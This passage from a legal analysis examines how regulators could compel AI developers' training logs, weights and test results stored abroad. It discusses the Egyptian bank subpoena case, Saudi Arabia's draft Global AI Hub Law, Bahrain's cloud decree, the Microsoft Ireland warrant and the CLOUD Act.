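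The exception should cover the training records and test results of a model that a state-owned developer sells to the public. It is harder to apply if the developer also supplies the model to its own country's army. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a subpoena is based on a company's possession of documents or on what the documents contain. If it is based on their contents, the developer might have to produce its test results but could withhold logs of how the army used the model.

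Losing immunity does not necessarily give an American court power over everything a foreign company holds. Judge Williams, who wrote separately, would have relied on the bank's ordinary business through its US office. But he called the prosecutors' theory outdated, because doing considerable business in the country does not on its own give a court access to a foreign company's files everywhere. The bank lost this point only because it had never raised it. A well-advised developer with a small sales office in California would raise it. The regulator's best reply would be that its request concerned the product that office sells.

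### When a company says foreign law forbids it

The bank also argued that complying would break Country A's law. The court required the bank to prove this, and it could not. It offered two short declarations from lawyers it had hired and, late in the appeal, a statement from a Country A regulator. None of these cited any of Country A's cases. According to *An Egyptian Bank Claimed Details of a Suspected $10 Million Payment*, on the legal-affairs blog emptywheel, passages that became public later show that the bank also argued that Chinese law might prevent lawyers from searching for documents in China.

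The appeals court therefore never had to choose between its own order and a foreign law that clearly forbade compliance. A data zone's statute could create such a conflict if it expressly banned disclosure rather than only keeping the host's police out. An opinion from the host's courts would then be much better evidence than the bank had.

### How far daily fines worked

The trial court fined the bank $50,000 a day but suspended the fine during the appeal. The fine began accruing in January 2019, after the Supreme Court refused to suspend it any longer. The bank then produced documents, and the fine stopped on 8 February while prosecutors checked them.

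The transcript of a 15 February hearing in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena 7049* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019) records a prosecutor's complaint that everything the government knew about the bank's search for documents had come through its lawyers, whose answers kept changing. She wanted someone from the bank to explain the search in court. The bank's lawyer said his client was exasperated and did not know where else to look. Judge Beryl Howell found "glaring unexplained gaps" in the documents and restarted the fine from 12 February. She refused to order the hearing the prosecutors wanted because the bank had to prove that it had complied, and she suggested that it could start with sworn statements from the people who had done the searching.

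In March the Supreme Court declined to review the fine, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court denies review in mystery grand jury subpoena case*. CNN found that the prosecutors were left with incomplete records, with the gaps Howell had described. The bank handed over documents under pressure, but the fine could not reveal what was missing. A regulator that receives training logs would have the same difficulty, and should ask at the start for a sworn account of who searched, where and how.

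A fine of $50,000 a day adds up to about $18 million a year, which a large AI developer could easily afford. But courts can set fines that grow. The D.C. Circuit had earlier upheld one against the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began at $5,000 a week and doubled every four weeks until it reached $80,000 a week.

A fine is also harder to collect than to impose. The appeals court treated collection as a separate question and did not decide it. Some legal systems would not allow the fine at all. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity bars courts from fining a foreign state for refusing to produce documents. It treats a state-owned company as the state only when the company is exercising sovereign authority, so a state-owned developer that sells its model commercially could seldom use that rule.

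## Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law and Bahrain's cloud decree

Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would offer foreign companies some of the protection that Luxembourg gives the records of two governments. Its telecoms and technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. In its announcement, CST (2025) described one kind of centre for foreign states and two for large AI and cloud companies that want to serve customers worldwide from Saudi Arabia.

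The draft does not appear to have become law. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025) ends with the close of the consultation. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the draft as not enacted, and in June 2026 an executive at the storage company NetApp still called it "under review" in an opinion piece on AETOSWire. By early December 2026, there was no sign that Saudi Arabia had amended or adopted it, or signed a hub agreement with any country. A developer that rents Saudi servers today therefore gets no protection from it.

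The draft law sets out who has authority over data and does not regulate AI. *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025), a note by a technology lawyer based in the kingdom, points out that only the title mentions AI, while the text refers to "advanced technologies". The draft leaves the safety of models to whichever state's law applies, and supplies no rules on dangerous models if that state has none.

The protection would apply to a "hub". Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a hub is a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia, or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one. Two racks in the same building could therefore have different legal status, so a regulator would need to know which one held a model's weights.

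### Private hubs: a foreign government's own data centre

A private hub would serve one foreign government, which the draft calls the guest country. The guest country would need a treaty with Saudi Arabia, and it would run the hub itself and apply its own law to everything inside. This is close to Estonia's arrangement in Luxembourg.

The draft provides for "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. Each treaty would set the scope of these immunities and privileges. Staff immunity would go beyond the Luxembourg agreements and could prevent a Saudi court from summoning a technician who works in a private hub.

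Saudi authorities could still enter in an emergency, but descriptions of the exception differ. O'Connell gives fire and national emergencies as examples. *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) lists emergencies for hubs in general, including floods and cybersecurity threats. If a model in a hub were attacking Saudi networks, officials might use the cybersecurity ground to enter and disconnect it. That ground would be much harder to use against a developer that had only failed to report a model's abilities. Stopping an attack also does not require copying the model or sharing it with a foreign regulator.

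The guest country must also respect international law and avoid compromising Saudi infrastructure or digital goals, according to Al Tamimi & Company's article-by-article summary of the draft, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). A breach would give Saudi Arabia grounds to complain, but apparently no right to search.

In a private hub, the guest country would need little help from Saudi courts to get its own data, because its own officials would run the machines. Saudi Arabia's duties would be mostly practical, such as protecting the site and keeping it connected.

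A guest country's regulator working in a data embassy would be on Saudi soil with Saudi consent, and the treaty would set the limits of that consent. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* describes data embassies as part of the foreign state's territory, but nothing in the published accounts of the draft supports this, and ordinary embassies do not have that status either.

### Extended hubs: a company under a treaty

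An extended hub would bring a private company under a treaty between two states. Clyde & Co describes the operator as hosting data and services for itself or its own subscribers under the guest country's law. O'Connell describes the operator as hosting data for the guest country, which would make the hub more like an outsourced private hub. CST's announcement supports Clyde & Co's reading, because it lists extended centres among those meant for AI and cloud companies. An American developer might therefore be able to train and run its models in one if the United States agreed.

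An extended hub would need two agreements, one between Saudi Arabia and the guest country and another with the operator. Pinsent Masons reports that the guest country would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with international good practice in data protection and cybersecurity. It could hardly give that guarantee without some way to check on the operator. At least one government would therefore know about the operator and have accepted responsibility for it.

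How much immunity the operator of an extended hub would have is uncertain. Al Tamimi & Company reports that the rules for private hubs would also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise. A second note from the law firm CMS, *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), describes the wording on privileges as much less clear for extended hubs than for private ones, and Singh describes the privileges as limited.

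These readings are compatible if the private-hub rules are only defaults that each treaty can narrow. But if a treaty between Saudi Arabia and the United States didn't mention immunity, an American developer could rely on those defaults to argue that Saudi police had to stay out of its server hall, as they would a government's. No private company has that protection in Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia could reply that immunities written for a state's staff and property make no sense for a company's. The draft's wording seems to allow both arguments.

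Al Tamimi & Company also notes that an operator remains subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless it has a specific exemption. An operator's office in Riyadh would normally hold contracts, invoices and staff records, which Saudi authorities could demand. These records might show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but they would not show what the customer's model can do.

### Virtual hubs: choosing the law through a customer's home

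A virtual hub would be a commercial service in which a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia and approved by the Saudi authorities hosts data for foreign customers. For each customer, the provider would name a designated foreign state whose law governs the customer's content. The customer must be domiciled or incorporated in that state. Saudi Arabia would also have to approve the state, but Clyde & Co notes that this does not necessarily require a treaty.

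The rule covers "customer content", which Pinsent Masons lists as the software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer or its end users store, transmit or process through the hub. For an AI developer, that would include source code, weights, training logs, raw test results and anything users typed into the model. It probably would not include the provider's business records, such as bills.

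Virtual hubs seem to have no immunity. CMS lists no privileges for them, and Singh notes that they lack the privileges a treaty would give. The draft places customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated state's courts and public authorities. This protects a customer from the ordinary powers of Saudi authorities but not from those of its home state.

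O'Connell explains that, under the draft, the designated state's authorities could order someone to produce, disclose or preserve the content. Saudi authorities would cooperate in enforcing such an order once it was final and executable. Al Tamimi & Company says the state's authorities would exercise "oversight, investigation and enforcement powers" over the content, so the rule extends beyond courts. A specialised AI regulator could qualify if its own country's law gave it the necessary powers.

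This could help that regulator, because the draft would give in advance some of the consent that enforcement abroad normally needs. A regulator in the designated state could send an order to a provider in Riyadh and then ask Saudi authorities to enforce it. It is less clear that the regulator could send inspectors, because the power covers the content and does not mention a right to visit the building.

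The requirement that an order be final could also slow urgent cases. An order to preserve training logs is most useful before the developer can delete them, and courts often issue such orders provisionally. A company could spend months appealing an order to produce test results, and Saudi authorities would have no duty to help until the appeals ended. The designated state could use its own powers over the developer in the meantime, but under the draft it would get no emergency help against an uncooperative provider.

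Saudi Arabia would keep a wide power to intervene. According to Pinsent Masons, its authorities could "take action" under Saudi or international law if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" or interference in another state's internal affairs.

The words "any other state" would let a country outside the arrangement ask for help. If criminals were using a model in a virtual hub to attack hospitals in Germany, Germany could ask Saudi Arabia to stop it, but Saudi Arabia would have no duty to agree. It could cut off the service without giving Germany any evidence, and it would probably not regard a missing safety report as a harmful act. The draft also preserves Saudi Arabia's safety, national security, diplomatic relations and sovereignty in general terms, so Saudi Arabia could refuse a foreign request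 on diplomatic grounds.

This power also means that the designated state's jurisdiction is not fully exclusive. A company worried about Saudi officials seeing its model weights would have to either trust the officials to use the exception narrowly or encrypt the weights so that the provider could not read them.

### Ending a hub, and finding one

The Saudi Council of Ministers could end a hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. Al Tamimi & Company reports that private and extended hubs would then keep their protection for the period set in their treaty, and virtual hubs for a transitional period of, for example, 120 days. Pinsent Masons says the extra time is meant to let customers move their data to another host.

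If a foreign regulator persuaded Saudi Arabia to close a virtual hub, the developer would therefore have about four months to move the evidence elsewhere. The regulator would do better to first have the designated state order the developer to preserve the evidence.

A regulator also has to find out which arrangement applies. The draft would create a "Competent Authority" to approve and monitor hubs, though the Council of Ministers has yet to choose it. O'Connell reports that the authority would keep a register of every hub, the foreign state it belongs to and the agreements behind it. If outsiders could consult the register, a regulator could learn which government to approach without relying on the developer. Otherwise, the regulator would have to ask the Saudi authority or demand the developer's hosting contract.

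### Who could demand data from each hub

The table shows what each kind of state could demand from the hub itself under the draft. Any state can also give orders to a developer under its domestic jurisdiction, whatever kind of hub the developer uses.

| Hub | Saudi Arabia | Guest country or designated state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | No demand for the data. It may enter in an emergency, on terms the treaty sets. | Yes. Its own officials run the hub under its own law. | No. It can ask the guest country. |
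| Extended | Uncertain. The private-hub rules apply unless the parties agree otherwise. It can demand records the operator keeps outside the hub, unless the operator is exempt. | Yes. Its law governs the operator's services, and it must guarantee the operator's compliance. | No. It can ask the guest country. |
| Virtual | Not normally for customer content. It may act against harm to itself or another state, or against interference. | Yes. It can order production, disclosure or preservation, and Saudi authorities help once an order is final. | No promise of help. It can ask the designated state for an order, or ask Saudi Arabia to act against harm. |

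### Bahrain's decree and other plans

Bahrain has had a law of this kind, Legislative Decree No. 56 on cloud services for foreign parties, since 2018. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), foreign jurisdictions, including Switzerland, can apply their own laws to designated cloud environments in Bahrain, and providers need individual approval.

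The Saudi virtual hub is the closest comparison to Bahrain's decree. Both serve commercial customers through local providers, and both rest on the host's own legislation, so the host could change the terms without asking the customer's government. Bahrain has no equivalent of the three Saudi hub types. A regulator investigating a developer that claims the decree's protection should therefore check whether Bahrain recognises the law of the developer's home state, and whether the provider and cloud environment have approval. If any of these is missing, ordinary Bahraini law should apply, and the regulator can ask Bahrain's authorities for help in the usual way.

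Where foreign law applies in a data zone, its prohibitions apply as well as its powers. Switzerland is a useful example. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to disclose a business secret to a foreign authority. A company can usually consent to the release of its own secrets, so the article would give a Swiss developer little excuse for withholding its own test results. It could be a more serious obstacle if the records contained a supplier's secrets, or if the regulator sought them from the cloud provider without the developer's consent.

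India and the United Arab Emirates have announced plans for data embassies without publishing comparable terms, and neither announcement settled who could demand the data. India's finance minister promised in the 2023 budget speech to facilitate data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat. France and the Emirates agreed in February 2025 to work on "virtual data embassies" for AI and cloud services.

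Countries still negotiating agreements could include a role for outside regulators. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, proposes a common framework for such agreements. ComplexDiscovery reports that the framework would require a log of every request for access or disclosure, including those from third parties, and would let an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the requests. The paper also recommends independent audits and safety evaluations of AI systems, with stricter evaluations for more sensitive work.

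No state has to follow the framework, and a log of requests would only show that requests had been made. But a joint commission would at least give a foreign regulator somewhere to send its request, which the Saudi draft does not. The framework also recommends encryption in which no intermediary holds a key. This would make some requests harder to meet, because a provider that followed the advice could not give anyone a readable copy of a customer's files.

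### The case that hub laws help regulators

Supporters of hub laws can point out that a regulator usually has to ask the host government for help, often without a treaty that covers the request. A hub law would settle in advance which state is in charge, and in a virtual hub the host would also promise to help enforce that state's orders.

Without such a law, a government that wants to keep its authority over sensitive data may require companies to store it at home. In Morgan Lewis' *Practitioner Perspective* (2025), Ksenia Andreeva, a partner at the firm, calls the Saudi model "an important alternative" to such requirements, which she notes can be expensive. The argument is stronger for AI than for most data, because training and running large models takes so much computing power. The World Economic Forum finds that only the United States and China come close to supplying all their own AI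 infrastructure. A small country could insist that its developers use local machines and accept that they will fall behind, or let them go abroad and lose some control. A hub would offer a third option, in which the country's own law would still apply to its developers' files in Saudi Arabia.

Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Frankfurt, suggests that a hub could allow the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules to apply without a complex procedure. If a developer incorporated in Ireland used a virtual hub, Ireland would be the designated state. EU regulations apply directly in Ireland, so they would govern the developer's content in Riyadh too.

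The Commission, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, is not an Irish authority, so Saudi Arabia could refuse to treat the Commission's orders as those of the designated state. The Commission might then have to ask an Irish court or agency to act for it. Saudi Arabia could avoid this problem by naming the Commission as a competent authority when it approved Ireland. It would have a commercial reason to do so, since European customers might hesitate to use a hub that put them in conflict with their own regulator.

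A regulator in Brussels could not enter a normal Saudi data centre either. If Saudi authorities would have refused to help anyway, the regulator loses very little when they promise to leave the data to another state, and it may gain a more helpful government to ask.

### The case that they let a developer choose its regulator

Critics can argue that large companies could get around the rule that ties the governing law to the customer's domicile or place of incorporation. The rule prevents a Californian company from picking the law of a state with which it has no connection. But the company could set up a subsidiary in an approved state with no AI regulator, transfer the weights to it, and have it sign the hosting contract. That state's law would then govern the content. The words "or incorporated" make this easier, since registering a company can take a few days and needs no laboratory or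 staff.

The enforcement gap that Yeong identified in commercial zones would be more serious for a model with dangerous abilities than for a company's payroll records. The designated state would have exclusive authority over the model but might have no one who knew how to examine it.

The features that lawyers recommend to clients would also worry a critic. Clyde & Co expects multinationals to value working within a legal framework they already know, and CMS suggests that hubs could reduce regulatory friction. Most companies want this for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding two sets of data protection rules. But Saudi Arabia would find it hard to distinguish these companies from a developer trying to avoid an investigation, because both would submit the same paperwork.

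Saudi Arabia could prevent the worst cases by refusing to approve states without a working AI regulator, or by requiring the customer to have its real head office in the designated state. The published accounts of the draft mention neither condition. Saudi Arabia also has a reason to approve states readily, since it is competing for customers.

The phrase "choosing one's regulator" is nevertheless an overstatement, because a developer that sells its model in the EU must still obey the AI Act even if it uses a hub. But a hub can help the developer choose who can check its answers to a regulator's questions. This matters because the regulator, like the prosecutors in the Egyptian bank's case, may be unable to tell what is missing. If the developer's files are in an ordinary data centre, a suspicious regulator can at least ask the host state to seize a copy or question the provider, whereas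 the host of a virtual hub has promised to leave those steps to the designated state.

The risk is therefore smallest for documents that the developer must write for the regulator in order to sell its model, and greatest for raw logs and test results, which a dishonest developer might edit before sending.

### An EU request when the designated state is the United States

Both arguments depend on how the designated state behaves, and the most likely designated state for a large AI developer is the United States. American cloud companies are expanding in Saudi Arabia. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business planned to open its first group of data centres there in December 2026. Amazon will also work with Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, to provide up to 50 megawatts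 of capacity in a Saudi AI zone by 2028. These would be ordinary data centres unless Saudi Arabia adopted the draft law and approved them as hubs.

Suppose that it did both. A developer incorporated in Delaware stores its model in a virtual hub run by a Saudi subsidiary of Amazon, with the United States as the designated state. The developer sells the model in Europe, and the AI Office demands the model's training logs and the raw results from its cybersecurity tests.

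Saudi law cannot take away the EU's own power over the developer, though the developer may argue that American authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over the files. The published accounts of the draft also don't mention any ban on a customer handing over its own content. The developer's staff in California could download the logs and send them to regulators in Brussels without asking Saudi authorities, so the hub makes almost no difference if the developer is honest.

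If the AI Office suspects that the developer has left something out, it might turn to Amazon, which has a large business in Europe and so has something to lose there. But Amazon's Saudi subsidiary would have a good reason to refuse, since the hub's rules give American authorities, not European ones, power over customer content. The subsidiary might also lack the key to decrypt the files. The AI Office could ask for the subsidiary's own records of how many chips the developer used and when. These records probably don't count as customer content, so Saudi authorities could obtain them and pass them on, but the draft would not require them to.

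The AI Office would then need American help, which it might get through the US courts. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the European Commission counts as a tribunal when it decides competition complaints. The Commission could reasonably argue that the ruling also covers an AI Act inquiry, since the inquiry could end in a fine that the EU courts can review, much as a competition case can.

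If a federal court agreed, it would order the developer to produce the logs. Because the order would come from a court of the designated state, the Saudi authorities would have to help enforce it once it was final. The AI Office would then have obtained Saudi help through the United States, which is roughly what supporters of hub laws promise.

This route may fail, though, because the statute allows a court to help but does not require it to. In the Intel case, the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the documents, and the trial court later refused to order Intel to produce them. A developer could also keep appealing until the model was out of date, before Saudi Arabia had a final order to enforce.

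The AI Office would be worse off if the US government opposed its investigation. American authorities could decline to help, and no one else would have authority over the content in the hub. They might also restrict the transfer of the weights, or a US court might forbid the developer to disclose a partner's trade secrets. If the court's order were final, Saudi authorities would be expected to help enforce it against the provider. The AI Office could still fine the developer or restrict its sales in Europe, but it could not check the logs itself.

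The favourable argument would work much better if the developer's European subsidiary had signed the hosting contract and Ireland were the designated state, because Irish authorities, unlike American ones, have a duty to cooperate with the Commission. The same files on the same server in Riyadh could therefore be fairly easy or nearly impossible for the AI Office to reach, depending on which of the developer's companies had signed the contract. The AI Office could ask for that contract early in an inquiry, since the developer would have a copy outside the hub.

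American authority over the hub could also affect the AI Office's tests. If its staff tested the model over a network connection, their questions and the model's answers would pass through the hub. The definition of customer content includes whatever a customer's end users transmit or process there. An American authority with the necessary powers could therefore order disclosure of the test questions, and EU rules that protect the Commission's archives would not bind it.

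## The Microsoft Ireland warrant and the CLOUD Act

Since 2018, a US statute called the CLOUD Act has let American police order an American cloud company to produce files wherever it stores them. Police can use it to get files kept in Riyadh without a hub law or Saudi Arabia's help. Congress passed the act during a long dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Both sides in that dispute made arguments that a developer and a regulator could repeat about a data zone.

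### A warrant for emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013, James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, found probable cause to believe that someone was using a Microsoft customer's email account for drug trafficking, and issued a warrant for the account's contents. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described what happened next in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016).

Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a Dublin data centre run by one of its subsidiaries. The company stored each account near where the customer said they lived, to reduce delays, and did not check this information. Its staff could retrieve the emails from the United States with a database program. Microsoft refused and asked Francis to quash, or cancel, the part of the warrant that covered the emails.

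Francis refused in 2014, and the chief judge of his court, Loretta Preska, upheld his decision. Microsoft then agreed to be held in contempt of court, which made the decision easier to appeal.

### Disclosure in America or a search in Ireland

The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when service providers may disclose their customers' communications and when the government can make them do so. The government conceded that the Act's warrant provisions did not apply abroad, but argued that this did not matter because the relevant conduct was disclosure, and Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States.

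Francis had accepted this view. He reasoned that no American official would enter the Dublin data centre and that Microsoft would do everything the warrant required in the United States. He compared the warrant to a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, which had long covered documents that a company controlled in other countries. He also worried that a criminal could put emails beyond a warrant's reach by giving a false address. The government would then have to use a slow treaty procedure, or would have no formal procedure if the country storing the emails had no treaty with the United States.

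Microsoft answered that a warrant, unlike a subpoena, traditionally authorises a search of a particular place, and that an American judge cannot authorise a search in Ireland. It argued that the relevant act was the invasion of the customer's privacy, which would happen in Dublin when Microsoft opened the account and copied the emails for the government.

The Second Circuit agreed with Microsoft in July 2016. Judge Susan Carney began from the rule that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and found no such indication in the 1986 Act. She concluded that the Act's warrant provisions were mainly meant to protect users' privacy. She reasoned that Microsoft would collect the emails as the government's agent, so the invasion of privacy would take place where the emails were stored.

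Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but doubted that storage location should matter so much for emails in the cloud. In January 2017 the full court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place. One dissenter, José Cabranes, argued that Microsoft could already move the emails between its servers whenever it liked, so the customer lost privacy only when the company gave the emails to the government.

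Cabranes had the better argument about an ordinary email service. A New Yorker who told Microsoft he lived in Ireland could have put his emails beyond an American warrant, even though Ireland had no particular interest in them. His argument is weaker for a data zone because the host has an interest in the data.

### What Ireland said

Ireland filed a brief. The Second Circuit listed the technology companies as supporting Microsoft, but did not list Ireland that way. Ireland told the court that it did not have to intervene in foreign lawsuits to protect its sovereignty, so an American judge could not treat its silence as consent. It offered to consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States as quickly as possible.

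Ireland did not claim that every order for data abroad was unlawful. Its Supreme Court had accepted that Irish courts could sometimes order a company to produce records from a foreign branch. *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a US Department of Justice white paper defending the CLOUD Act, later listed Ireland among the countries that claim this power.

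Carney still gave Ireland's interests some weight. She did not think a judge could dismiss them merely because Microsoft had an office in the United States.

### Congress ends the case

According to the Department of Justice, some American companies refused to hand over data stored abroad after the 2016 ruling, even when the crime and the suspects were American. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, but Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (2018) before the Court could rule. The president signed it on 23 March 2018, and the government obtained a new warrant for the same emails.

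On 17 April 2018, the Supreme Court declared *United States v. Microsoft Corp* moot because the parties no longer had a dispute, and it set aside the appeals court's 2016 judgment. That judgment is therefore no longer binding, but the Supreme Court never decided whether the relevant act was the disclosure or the search. Congress settled the matter for one type of order with a new rule.

### Control instead of location

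Section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, added by the CLOUD Act, requires service providers to preserve or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. Congress did not define this phrase. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, examines it.

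American courts have long used the same words for evidence in lawsuits, but they disagree about what "control" means. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the file, while others ask whether it can obtain the file in practice. Suppose a Saudi subsidiary holds a model's weights, and engineers at its California parent can log in and download them. The parent has control under the practical test, and probably under the legal test too if it owns the subsidiary and can direct its managers. If an independent Saudi company runs the servers and its only tie to an American firm is a software license, the American firm may have no control under either test.

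The Department of Justice says that whether a company controls a subsidiary's data depends on the facts of each case. A court must also have jurisdiction over the company that receives the order. Jurisdiction is easiest to establish over American companies, but a US court can also have it over a foreign company that directs enough of its business at American customers.

### The providers and orders it covers

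The Act applies only to businesses that offer the public a way to send and receive electronic communications, and to those that offer the public computer storage or processing. The 1986 statute had already defined both kinds. The Department of Justice gives email, phone, social media and cloud storage companies as examples, and excludes businesses that merely use the internet, such as some online shops.

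A cloud company that rents out machines for training models should count as a processing service. A developer that runs a chatbot and stores users' conversations probably counts too, at least for those conversations. It is not a service provider for its own training logs, because it does not keep them for a customer.

Section 2713 did not create a new kind of order. The government must still use the procedures in the 1986 Act, which become stricter as the material becomes more private:

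| Material | What the government needs | Example for a cloud company with an AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details, such as name, connection times and payment source | A subpoena | Who rents the machines |
| Other records about the customer, but not the contents of its files | A court order, with specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Which machines the customer used |
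| Contents of stored files and messages | Normally a warrant, with probable cause | Weights, training logs, test results |

The 1986 Act also lets the government obtain some contents without a warrant if it notifies the customer. But in 2010 another federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects emails held by a provider, and prosecutors now normally get a warrant.

The 1986 Act probably covers model weights when a customer uploads training data and code to a cloud company and uses the company's machines to produce them. Weights do not look much like a "communication", but the Act also covers files that a processing service creates from what a customer sends it.

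### When a provider can object

A provider ordered to disclose the contents of a customer's communications has 14 days to ask a court to quash or change the order because of a conflict with foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Such a government has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object.

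The court can grant the request only if disclosure would break that law, the customer is foreign, and the interests of justice favour the change. Congress listed eight factors for judging the interests of justice, including the importance of the evidence, the likely penalties for the provider, and whether the government could obtain the information in a less damaging way. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but does not have to hand it over unless the court finds an urgent reason, such as a danger to someone's life.

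This procedure would rarely help an AI developer in a data zone. A company incorporated in the United States is a United States person, so its cloud provider could not use the procedure for the company's files. Saudi Arabia has no agreement with the United States, so a provider could not rely on Saudi law under the procedure, even if the customer were French. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* that the general judge-made rules on respect for foreign law, known as comity, still apply to countries without an agreement.

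### Agreements with other states

The 1986 Act also restricts what American providers can give foreign governments. Before 2018, British police who wanted a London suspect's messages from an American company usually had to ask the US government for help under a treaty, even if the whole crime had happened in London. The CLOUD Act lets the United States make agreements that lift this restriction. Britain's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

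Under such an agreement, foreign police can send their own order directly to an American company. The agreement lifts the American legal ban on disclosure but does not require the company to comply, so the foreign state must enforce the order under its own law. The foreign state must also remove its own legal barriers to American orders.

The US attorney general has to certify that the other country protects privacy and respects human rights and the rule of law, and the secretary of state has to agree. Saudi Arabia would have difficulty meeting these conditions. But no court can review the certification, so the outcome would depend largely on the administration in power.

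Congress also required each order to concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The foreign state may not target people in the United States or United States persons anywhere. This protection extends to companies, so British police investigating a Delaware developer could not use Britain's agreement to get the developer's files from its cloud company.

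### Why an AI regulator gains little

The CLOUD Act supports criminal investigations. A developer that files a safety report late or leaves out a test may face a civil penalty, but it usually has not committed a crime, so a judge would have no basis for a warrant. An American agency with its own subpoena power might be able to find out from a cloud company who rents certain machines, but it could not get the customer's test results that way.

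A foreign AI regulator has even less access, because the 1986 Act gives powers only to American federal, state and local bodies. The Department of Justice says the agreements with other countries do not cover civil, administrative or commercial inquiries. Britain could not use its agreement to help the AI Office either, because Congress barred partner states from issuing orders to obtain information for a third government.

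The 1986 Act generally forbids a provider to disclose the contents of customers' files, and it has no exception for a foreign regulator's civil demand. It could therefore prevent an American cloud company from disclosing those contents to the AI Office, even if the company were willing and the host state had no objection.

The developer can remove this obstacle, because a cloud company may disclose a customer's files with the customer's consent. The AI Office could therefore order the developer to give that consent in writing. This would be useful if the Office wanted to compare the developer's copy of its training logs with the cloud company's.

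### A developer's own weights and a customer's weights

A regulator can use an ordinary subpoena to reach a developer's own material, so it does not need the CLOUD Act for that. In *Marc Rich* (1983), a US grand jury investigating tax evasion demanded records from a Swiss commodities trader. The company argued that the documents were abroad, but the Second Circuit held that this was no defence, because the company was under the court's jurisdiction and the suspected offence had affected the United States.

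In the Microsoft case, Carney distinguished *Marc Rich* rather than rejecting it, because the Swiss trader had to produce its own business records, whereas Microsoft was a caretaker for someone else's emails. She noted that the Second Circuit had never upheld a subpoena that made a caretaker fetch another person's private material from abroad. So even the ruling most favourable to foreign storage gave a developer no reason to withhold its own test results.

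A grand jury, a party to a lawsuit or an agency with the necessary statutory power can issue a subpoena or a similar demand. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, could demand test results from a developer it suspected of lying about a model's safety. At this stage, it would not matter whether the results were stored in Riyadh or San Francisco.

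Model weights are more awkward to demand than reports. A subpoena can cover "documents, records, or things", which is broad enough to include weights, but the developer could object that a copy in a government office might be stolen. A judge might then order an inspection on a secured machine, as American courts often do with source code.

If a cloud company holds a customer's model weights, the US government normally needs a warrant to get them from the company. For example, if a French developer rented servers in Saudi Arabia from an American cloud company, US prosecutors with probable cause could obtain the developer's weights from the cloud company despite the servers' location. The Department of Justice advises prosecutors to ask a business customer directly where practical, unless doing so would harm the investigation.

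Some models fall into both groups. A developer may let a bank adapt a copy of its model with the bank's data, then host the adapted version. The original weights belong to the developer, and an ordinary subpoena can reach them. The adapted weights and the bank's conversations with the model are more like the customer emails that Microsoft stored. A regulator would avoid much of this difficulty by asking the bank for the adapted weights and conversations and the developer for the original weights.

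### Whether a host's immunity would change the answer

The Saudi draft apparently does not stop customers from handing over their own files, so a developer that received an American subpoena could not argue that Saudi law barred it from complying. A court would have a harder decision if a host country made disclosure a crime.

The leading case on such conflicts is *Aérospatiale* (1987), which arose from a plane crash in Iowa. The injured people sued two manufacturers owned by the French state and demanded documents kept in France. The companies replied that a French law prohibited disclosure and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence abroad in civil and commercial cases.

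The US Supreme Court held that using the treaty was optional and that a foreign blocking law does not remove an American court's power to order production. A judge should still weigh the foreign state's interests. The Court pointed to five considerations: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it is available from another source, and which country's interests would suffer more.

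The importance and precision factors would favour a regulator that requested the results of a named cybersecurity test. The origin of the records would favour the developer if it trained and tested the model in the zone. Whether the regulator could get the records another way depends on the zone. If the host would help through its own courts, a judge might make the regulator try that first, but a host that has promised not to touch the data can hardly offer an alternative.

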